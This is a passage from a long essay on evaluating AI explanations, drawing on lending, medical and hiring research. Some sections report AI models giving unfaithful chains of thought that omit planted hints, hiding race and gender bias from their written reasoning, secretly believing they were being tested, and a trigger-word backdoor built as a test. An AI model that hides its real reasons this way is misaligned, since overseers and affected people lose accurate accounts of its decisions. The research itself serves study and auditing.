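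Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP both estimate Shapley values, but their errors in the cancellation test were 0.055 and 0.470 respectively, presumably because they estimate the values differently. If a lender tells a regulator only that it uses SHAP, the regulator still doesn't know how accurate the lender's SHAP values are.

The tests also uncovered a fault in Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks. Its version of DeepLIFT, another attribution method, gave large attributions to features that had no effect on the network's prediction. The error was 62.9 with the default settings and fell to zero when Lee and colleagues applied the method as its inventors intended. Someone who saw only the attributions would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

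The test on text used a small language model trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. A good explanation of that response should point to the trigger word. In the version of the model that responded most reliably, removing parts of the prompt one at a time scored a perfect 1 for identifying the trigger, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37 and integrated gradients 0.04. Integrated gradients depend on intermediate steps between a baseline and the input, but text has no intermediate steps between one word and another.

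### What counts as the right answer

Even when researchers know exactly how a model works, they still have to define what a correct attribution is. Lee and colleagues mostly reset inputs to a baseline and measured the effect. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) used a much smaller change for tabular data. They trained a network on three features, lowered one feature at a time by a hundredth of its range, and recorded how much the output changed.

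Plain gradients scored 0.98 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients, 0.60 for Kernel SHAP and 0.56 for LIME. But a gradient is the effect of a very small change, so this definition almost guarantees that gradients will score highest.

The loan example has the same difficulty. If the right answers are the 16, 18 and 6 points that the applicant would regain by fixing each problem alone, two of her three Shapley values (12, 14 and 6) count as wrong. A lender should therefore choose a benchmark that measures the same quantity its letter reports. Fixing one problem at a time is a sensible test of advice about a single change, but a letter that divides up the whole gap between the applicant and someone with no problems needs a different test.

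Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also tested silhouettes of artificial birds, whose parts they could delete. If removing the wings changed the network's output, the wings mattered. No method scored above 0.38 for similarity. The scoring gives every pixel in a wing the same importance, which may partly explain the low scores. When they turned the outlines into time series, the best method, which hides random stretches of the series, scored 0.52. Kernel SHAP scored 0.007, perhaps because it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature.

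In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) checked explanations against the rule that generated the data rather than against the trained network. Each of three artificial tasks had 20 features, of which only five or six mattered. The paper's new gradient method scored best on most measures. In the task where features interacted, the method still gave 40% of its attribution to irrelevant features, compared with 50% for SHAP and 63% for LIME.

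These percentages may overstate the methods' errors. The network got every training case right in that task but only 84% of new ones, so it had memorised some of the noise in its data. If the network used irrelevant features, a faithful explanation should include them, but this benchmark would count them as errors.

The real data had no rule to check the explanations against, so Katakam replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their average values and retrained the network. Accuracy should fall quickly if a method has found the important features. The test used records of people's incomes and credit-card defaults, and all five methods had very similar results. On the income data, integrated gradients came first and the new method last, while on the credit data, LIME came first and the new method third.

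This test averages attributions over many people, so it can't show whether the explanation in any one person's refusal letter was right. It also measures a retrained network, which may learn to use other features that carry the same information. When Katakam removed the supposedly most important features from the income data, accuracy rose slightly at first for four of the five methods.

### Planting a hint

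To test the reasons that a language model writes for its own answers, researchers can add something to the prompt that they know sways the answer and see whether the model mentions it. The experiment usually goes like this:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. Select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
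4. Check whether its stated reasoning admits that the hint played a part.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 either worked examples in which the right answer was always option A or a remark suggesting a particular answer. The remark had the larger effect, lowering GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 tasks. The models' written reasoning supported the wrong answers but almost never mentioned what had influenced them.

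Later models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and researchers hoped this reasoning would be more faithful. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

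The result also depends on which text researchers read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, found hint-related keywords in 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the visible answers. A lender would normally send an applicant an explanation based on the visible answer, so the applicant would get the text that leaves out more.

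Keywords are a crude measure because a model can mention a hint without stating that it followed it. For example, it might write that the professor prefers B but that it will work out the answer independently, and then choose B. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same experiment in two ways. A Claude model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, and a combination of keyword patterns and other language models rated 82.6% faithful. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people, the ratings differed by 43 points. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a rise or fall between two generations of models may come from the scoring.

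A hint experiment can show that a model left out something that influenced it, but not that the rest of the reasoning is true, even if the model mentions the hint. It also tests only influences that researchers have thought of in advance.

Another possible check is to ask the model to explain a false outcome. Wang suggests swapping outcomes when testing accounts of human decisions, and the idea would work for a loan too. Suppose a lender tells a language model that the applicant who scored 38 was approved, when she was in fact refused, and asks why. If the model describes her strengths as confidently as it explained the refusal, its confidence is no evidence that its explanation of the refusal is correct.

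### Bias missing from the stated reasons

Applicants' names allow a more realistic test than planted hints, because almost every real application includes one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from people in information technology and asked the models whether to interview each person. They changed only the details that signalled race or gender, so any consistent difference in the results had to come from those details.

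The prompts told the models not to discriminate, which nearly eliminated the differences in a simple version of the task. When the prompt also described a real company, such as Meta, and its culture, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gaps across all models and settings were about 12 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

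Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the measurable bias at first, but the bias returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for references to race or gender, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision flipped when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned that signal. A rejected candidate who read the reasoning would have found only ordinary comments about qualifications.

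Some of the 63 candidates may have been borderline cases whose outcome any small change could have flipped, so not every flip proves racial or gender bias. But random flips would not favour the same groups across models and companies. The study compared only Black with White candidates and male with female candidates, and its prompts did not include detailed job descriptions.

Removing names from applications might not solve the problem. In another test, the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network at one of four universities. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. University names can also signal other things, such as prestige.

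Karvonen and Marks had a further way to test whether race was the cause. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. Using separate, invented scenarios, they found the direction in these numbers that best distinguished one racial group from another, and did the same for gender. They then changed the activations while the model was reading a résumé:

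v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction for race or gender, and b is the halfway point between the two groups. The calculation moves the part of v that signals race or gender to the halfway point and leaves the rest unchanged. In the open models, where the researchers could change activations, this usually reduced the gap to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. It also reduced the bias linked to universities, which makes it more likely that the models had used universities as a sign of race.

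This is stronger evidence than a written reason, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the decisions changed with it. The intervention also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by less than half a point in two models and by 3.7 points in a third.

### Translating internal activity into text

Karvonen and Marks already suspected race and gender. A regulator or developer may not know what to look for, and would benefit from a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two language models. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original:

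activations → description → reconstructed activations

The second model can't reconstruct the activations well unless the description contains some information about them. But training doesn't directly reward the two models for true or readable descriptions. A description's wording could help the second model even if the description contains a false statement.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other means. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested, and independent methods supported this. They also tried the tool on a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, so the problem was already known. AI agents with access to the descriptions were better at finding the problem than agents using other methods.

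The descriptions can also include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. In hiring, this might alert an auditor that a model had guessed a candidate's gender from an anonymous résumé. To establish whether the guess affected the decision, the auditor would still have to change the résumé or the activations and see whether the outcome changed.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved "lens", a tool that lists concepts a model represents partway through its calculations but doesn't write full descriptions. It revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning better than earlier versions did, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe this result as preliminary.

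Demand for these tools is growing because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people who read the text will miss more of the reasons behind the models' answers.

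Lindsey says Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. These monitors can be useful even if they sometimes raise false alarms, because someone can investigate before acting. If a lender put a description of its model's activations in a refusal letter without checking it, any error would reach the applicant.

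## Experiments on how people use explanations

Even an explanation that matches the model exactly doesn't help a reader who misunderstands or ignores it. Researchers have studied how two groups of people use explanations. Loan officers, doctors and others who decide with a model's help have to judge when to follow or overrule it. Decision subjects, like the applicant who scored 38, have to work out why they got their result and whether to challenge it.

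### Predicting a model's decisions

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by asking them what it will do next. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether more accurate explanations produce better understanding. The 200 participants, all with university degrees, saw wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map, like those that attribution methods produce, highlighted the part of the line that the AI had used.

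Baer and colleagues simulated the AI. They invented both the lines and the rule that determined its answers, so they knew the correct explanation and could move the highlighting off target by an exact amount. For one group, the highlighting completely covered the part of the line that determined the answer. For the others, it overlapped that part by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would get half of them right.

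| Correctness of explanation | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants' accuracy clearly fell when the explanations were only 70% or 55% correct. The result for 85% was inconclusive. That group scored 6.6 points lower than the group with perfect explanations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so a slightly inaccurate explanation might do no harm, or quite a lot. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, presumably because people at 70% were already close to guessing.

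With perfect explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others did little better than chance, a split not visible in the averages. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got above 75%. The heat map showed people where to look, but they had to discover for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Some never did, and 23 people across all four groups described only the highlighting when asked what pattern the AI used.

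People who predicted well could not always describe the rule. Of the 23 people who did best with perfect explanations, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. The last 11 may have learned to use the highlighting without forming a correct idea of the rule, or they may have struggled to put it into words. Similarly, a bank employee could predict which files the model will reject and still tell a customer the wrong reason.

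People were also poor judges of their own understanding. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That fell to 40% when the explanations were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct, although predictions in both cases were barely better than chance. People's ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only modestly. A lender that asked its staff whether the explanations made sense would learn least when the explanations were wrong.

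Baer and colleagues chose an abstract task so that nobody could use prior knowledge. Loan officers know something about late payments, which might help them reject a bad explanation or make a false one look convincing. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from it whether a 55% correct explanation is worse than none. Earlier experiments they review suggest that wrong explanations can do harm. In one, incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. In another, on architectural styles, people who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse when they later worked alone.

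### Catching a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether people who understand a model notice when it goes wrong. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. All versions gave the same predictions for the apartments the researchers compared, so only the presentation could account for differences in behaviour.

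People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow the model more closely when doing so would have helped them. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.5 million. Participants who saw the two-feature formula gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, the closest of any group to the model's inflated price.

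Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked unusual apartments because the formula gave them too much to take in. Two results fit this idea. The disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimate before seeing the model's, and in the fourth for participants who received a message pointing out the unusual apartments.

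This counts against the argument that readable models help people find errors, though it doesn't refute it. Rudin's examples involve analysts who work with a model and its data for months, whereas these participants were members of the public recruited online for a short task. A bank employee checking hundreds of files a week may be more like the participants than the analysts. While following how the lender's formula subtracts 8, 10, 6 and another 8 points, she could easily forget to check whether the late payments belong to the applicant.

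In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who already see an AI's answer and how confident it is. Crowdworkers, about 100 in each condition, judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words behind each answer highlighted were right 88% of the time, so the explanation had no measurable benefit. Explanations prepared by a human expert did not help significantly either.

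The overall figure combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the law questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but not enough to raise their overall accuracy. On the reviews, they had a good reason to try to do better than the AI, because it was right 84% of the time and they earned a bonus for exceeding 90%.

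A biased AI can mislead professionals too, even when it explains its predictions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Without AI, participants got 73% of diagnoses right. A deliberately biased AI reduced this by 11.3 percentage points when it gave no explanation and by 9.1 points when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray influenced its prediction. The difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance.

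The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that diagnosed pneumonia because a patient was 80 or older. The heat maps shown to clinicians highlighted irrelevant details such as low bone density. An expert in image models might have recognised the bias from these maps, but the clinicians mostly did not, perhaps because a coloured patch on an X-ray looks much the same whether it marks an infection or ageing bone.

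Explanations sometimes add little even when the AI is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The gain from heat maps was not statistically significant, and practice might account for part of it because the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence.

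Language models can now explain AI decisions with fluent arguments instead of coloured highlights, which may increase overreliance on the AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations didn't meaningfully improve people's accuracy or make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. People did follow the AI more, and their reliance on its wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on its right ones. They also took longer to decide when given persuasive explanations, which suggests that they weren't just skipping the text but doesn't prove that they checked it.

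### When explanations reduce overreliance

Following a model's advice when it is wrong is called *overreliance*. It can increase while overall accuracy improves, which makes some positive results hard to interpret. Suppose people choose between two answers, and an explanation makes them follow correct advice more often by r percentage points and wrong advice more often by w. If the model is right in a share a of cases, then

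change in accuracy = a × r − (1 − a) × w

If a model is right 84% of the time, an explanation that raises agreement by 5 percentage points, whether the model is right or wrong, improves people's accuracy by 4.2 − 0.8 = 3.4 points, even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model were right half the time, the same explanation would not improve accuracy.

This helps to explain the favourable result in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, which included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes clinicians agree with it more often must improve their accuracy. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends studying different kinds of AI error.

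In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), some of the advice people received was wrong. Explanations in plain language raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from no change to 33%. Someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 63.5% of the time. The paper found no sign that the explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong, or that they made people worse at overruling wrong advice. Splitting the advice up by type of input did make people worse at overruling it when it was wrong.

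In other experiments, explanations did reduce overreliance. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. On easy mazes, an explanation made little difference because people could check the answer without it. On hard mazes, an explanation that was easy to follow made them less likely to accept a wrong answer. Explanations that took more effort to check worked less well. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

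Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation is almost as much work as doing the task unaided, it makes sense to skip it and trust the AI. On this view, the failures in earlier experiments do not come from an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

Effort can't be the only factor, since the clinicians with the biased AI could see its heat maps at a glance. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld propose in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer. Anyone can trace a line drawn through a maze and see whether it hits a wall, but a doctor shown a highlighted patch on an X-ray still has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia.

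This distinction explains more of the results than effort alone does, and it matters for lending. An employee who reads that late payments lowered an applicant's score by 6 points can't tell from this whether the applicant will repay a loan. If the explanation lists the accounts with late payments, the employee can check whether they belong to the applicant. So an explanation might help staff catch mistakes in the data but be almost useless for catching mistakes in the model's estimate of risk, because nobody can verify a prediction on the day of the decision.

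The type of explanation also affects how people judge an AI's answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on decisions about tutoring, describes an earlier experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. When the AI's answer was right but its explanation was flawed, most people tried to make sense of the explanation rather than doubt the answer. Misleading pictures were often more persuasive than mistakes in the text, and the two together could doubly mislead people. People became more suspicious when the picture and the text contradicted each other. A bank could therefore show its staff two independent explanations and flag any conflict, but explanation methods conflict so often that staff might soon ignore the flags.

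Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people, for example by asking them to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. These measures reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited most. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this, since seeing the formula did no harm when people had already committed to their own estimate.

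### What the pooled results show

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* reports that, across more than 300 effect sizes in the meta-analysis, whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to how well the combination performed.

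An earlier meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues reached a compatible result. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes it as finding that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions beyond what the AI's prediction achieves alone. Comparing people who have an explained AI with people who have no AI will usually make a benefit of the prediction look like a benefit of the explanation.

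Explanations can matter on individual tasks even when their average effect is near zero. If they help people on hard mazes but mislead them about beer reviews, the two effects can cancel out. The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose, and few of those tasks resemble the work of a bank's lending department. Study quality is another concern, since the review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, 15.7% of its total, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see either counterfactual explanations or one of two kinds of attribution. The counterfactual group scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts, so the result may not carry over to clinicians.

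The pooled results show that attaching an explanation to a model's output is not enough to make the human reviewer a reliable safeguard. A lender that relies on its staff to catch bad refusals would need to test them on files containing known errors, with and without explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI gained most when the people were better at the task than the AI. If a scoring model estimates risk more accurately than any employee, employees can probably contribute most by adding information the model lacks, such as the applicant's new job contract.

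### How fair a decision seems

Experiments with decision subjects usually ask people to imagine that a decision is about them. Reuben Binns and colleagues conducted three such studies for *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (2018), on automated decisions about matters such as loans, insurance and promotions. They compared four styles of explanation:

- how much each input counted for or against the person
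- which changes would have altered the outcome
- a similar case from the past
- statistics about people in the same categories

When participants saw only one style of explanation throughout, the style made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were, and the type of decision mattered more. When they saw several styles, they rated the comparison with a similar case worse than some of the others. The first result is probably the better guide to how a real applicant would react, because she receives one letter and has nothing to compare it with. A lender that asked focus groups to choose between four draft letters would overestimate how much the choice matters to applicants.

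Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) addressed accountability more directly in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They gave 267 people a loan scenario and varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations improved people's view of the information they received, and the chance to contest improved their view of the procedure. Both views contributed to how fair people found the decision overall, with no sign that either strengthened the other's effect. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

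So people themselves do not see an explanation as a substitute for an appeal. The result on oversight is more surprising, given how much weight the law puts on human involvement. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people how they would like an algorithmic decision to be reviewed. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a quick answer and a chance to take part. The oversight result may therefore depend on when the human gets involved. People might care a great deal about having someone listen to them after a refusal, even if they care little whether an employee glanced at their file before it.

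Perceived fairness is also easy to influence without making decisions any fairer. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl had participants guess people's occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. Some explanations highlighted words that revealed gender, and others highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job. Highlighting gendered words made participants more likely to overrule suggestions that matched gender stereotypes, while highlighting seemingly relevant words led them to accept such suggestions even when they were wrong. Neither kind of explanation helped participants tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

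A lender's model could use postcodes that correlate closely with ethnicity, while the letters explaining its decisions mention only income and debt. If applicants judge fairness by the features listed, most will find these letters acceptable. High fairness ratings would then reflect how applicants see the letters, so an auditor looking for discrimination would have to examine the decisions.

### Whether people can contest a decision

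A person can feel entitled to object to a decision without having grounds for an objection. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether common types of explanation would help a customer whose bank had refused a loan. They contacted about thirty specialists in data protection and AI, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The refusals came from a model that was trained on German credit records and was right 81.5% of the time.

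Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the model's general behaviour and two of three explanations of a single refusal. The three were a SHAP chart, a pair of counterfactuals from DiCE, and two rules from the LORE method, one that accounts for the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

Even these experts struggled with the explanations. They found the general SHAP chart of little use to a customer because it contained nothing about her case. Comments on the individual SHAP chart ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". Some experts found LORE clearer than the other explanations, but one thought it too hard for an ordinary bank customer. A small majority thought the counterfactuals suitable for contesting the refusal, but the experts mostly considered them unclear to an average consumer and inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

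Their comments suggest why. One expert noted that a counterfactual lets a customer check whether the bank entered her data correctly. Another thought it would please customers by showing them how to improve their chances, but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. This is close to Huang and Grote's distinction between recourse and contestation, but here it comes from people reading the explanations. A third remark suggests that customers may need little to start a dispute, since they "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

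The experts saw one case in which the model had correctly classed the customer as high-risk and another in which it was wrong. Their answers hardly differed between the two cases. Since they were assessing the explanations, not looking for errors, this doesn't show that they would have missed the mistake. A useful follow-up would repeat the study and ask the experts which refusal should be overturned.

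Several experts wanted plain text alongside the charts. In two interviews, participants argued strongly for adding a justification, because the explanations mostly lacked the arguments a person would want to make. Some experts raised concerns in the interviews about a conflict of interest between the bank and its customers. None did so in the questionnaire, perhaps because it asked them to answer as the bank's in-house legal adviser. State and colleagues present their findings as the views of a small group of chosen experts and do not claim that the findings hold generally.

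Experiments with paid volunteers, or with lawyers in an imaginary bank, cannot show how often people would win an appeal. They may exaggerate people's willingness to contest a refusal, because an online participant only has to tick a box, whereas a real customer has to find documents, write letters and perhaps annoy a bank she still needs. They may also understate people's ability to contest, because a real applicant knows her own history and might see immediately that a late payment on her file belongs to someone else, which a volunteer judging an invented file cannot do.

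Invented stakes also affect the experiments on overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money, so participants paid a few cents per answer may trust a model more blindly than people deciding on a real diagnosis or mortgage. Real employees, however, work under time pressure, and a manager may question them for overruling the model but not for following it, which could make them rely on it more. The experiments don't settle which effect is stronger. They also leave out the part of accountability in which a forum questions the decision maker and can impose consequences. Without a real appeal, a study can measure whether a letter satisfies people but not whether the lender ever has to reverse its decision.

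### Explaining the model and the facts of the case

People may want something from an explanation that neither model explanations nor well-written prose provides on its own. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of why software had labelled product reviews as fake. They interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews, then had a language model write explanations using the kinds of clue those people described. In one explanation, the clue was that a reviewer had bought a single item as both a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

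In the main study, 166 people compared these texts with versions of the reviews that highlighted the words most important to the software's output. They used a scale from −2 (strongly favouring the highlights) to +2 (strongly favouring the text). The average was 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability and 0.83 for mental effort, where the text's advantage was smallest. Ratings for satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), so people seem to have formed one general impression and used it for both.

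Naveed and colleagues did not check whether the texts matched the software's reasoning, so the ratings show only that the texts were plausible. The contradiction about the presents is a good reason to distrust the review, but the software may have labelled it fake for some other reason.

In their open comments, participants treated an explanation as an account of both why the software had called the review fake and whether the review really was fake. Many moved between the two questions without separating them. Naveed and colleagues conclude that people hold explanations accountable to both the model's procedure and the facts of the case, and recommend testing explanations against both.

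The participants were judging reviews by strangers, and none of them had lost anything because of the software. The loan applicant could still make the same two demands of her letter. She can check the facts against her own bank statements, but she needs the lender's cooperation, or a regulator with access to the model, to check a claim about the model.

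## What happens with deployed systems

Organisations rarely publish their models or the letters they send. Most of what outsiders know about explanations in practice comes from industry surveys, a few studies of what people receive, one large public database, and court and inquiry records.

### Which methods firms use, and for whom

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK financial firms, survey the industry's use of AI every two years or so. The third survey received answers from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of the firms using AI applied some explanation method. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which ranks features by their general influence on a model, and Shapley values (64%). Over half of the firms used three or more methods. Gradient-boosted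 trees were the most common models, with 32% of reported uses. This may help explain why Shapley values are popular, since Tree SHAP can compute them exactly for such models.

These are percentages of firms, so a bank that explains one of its fifty models counts the same as a bank that explains all of them. The percentages also don't show who reads the explanations.

The best evidence on who reads model explanations dates from 2020. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at around thirty organisations. Most of the explanation tools they heard about were for engineers debugging models, and few reached the people the models affected. The interviewees were not a random sample, and more explanations may reach customers now because the CJEU has since ruled on credit scores.

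The regulators published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the survey had 196 respondents, of whom 105 completed the full version. It found that 86% of firms used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the regulators warn that the respondents and its scope have changed. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously or reviewing them periodically. A firm without these checks may not know whether an explanation it prepared carefully before launch still holds a year later.

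### What insurers and lenders tell people

For a study published in 2022, Jacob Dexe, Ulrik Franke and colleagues tested the GDPR's right to information by recruiting insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask 26 insurers how they set premiums. The answers varied and many had gaps. Part of the reason may be that the law's wording differs between languages. The English text refers to "meaningful" information about the logic of a decision, the Dutch text to "useful" information, and the Polish text to important information about the principles behind the decision.

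An earlier study by Dexe, Jonas Ledendal and Franke (2020) covered seven insurers that together held 90–95% of the Swedish home insurance market. Some sent lists of factors, some gave examples and some described the logic. At least three probably took longer to respond than the GDPR allows. The customers in both studies were volunteers with no dispute to settle, and an insurer might answer more carefully if it expected a lawsuit. Insurers could also argue that setting a premium was not the kind of automated decision the right covers. Both studies came before the CJEU spelled out what an explanation must contain, and nobody seems to have repeated them since.

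Less is known about US adverse action notices, although lenders have been sending them for decades. The letters are private, and there is no public archive from which a researcher could draw a sample. The closest substitute covers mortgages. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most mortgage lenders report each application to the government, and for a refusal they select up to four reasons from a fixed list:

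- debt-to-income ratio
- employment history
- credit history
- collateral
- insufficient cash
- unverifiable information
- incomplete application
- refusal of mortgage insurance
- other

The debt-to-income ratio is usually the most common reason for refusal. The public records also include that ratio, in bands for many applicants, so a researcher can check roughly whether applicants refused for high debts really had them. The records omit credit scores, so the same check is impossible for credit history. The recorded reasons are those the lender reported to the government, and the letter to the applicant may have been more specific. The woman who scored 38 was not applying for a mortgage, so there would be no public record of her refusal.

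The evidence is better on what people find when they see their data. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had 1,001 consumers go through their credit reports with a trained helper and dispute anything that looked wrong. According to its 2012 report to Congress, one in four identified an error that might affect their credit score. One in five got at least one report corrected, and for about one in twenty the score changed by more than 25 points. The participants hadn't just been refused a loan, and the study had no comparison group without a helper. Still, many found the kind of error that a refusal letter would not reveal.

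### Reasons for removing posts

The largest collection of stated reasons comes from content moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post, restrict its visibility or suspend an account. All but the smallest platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The database has since received billions of statements.

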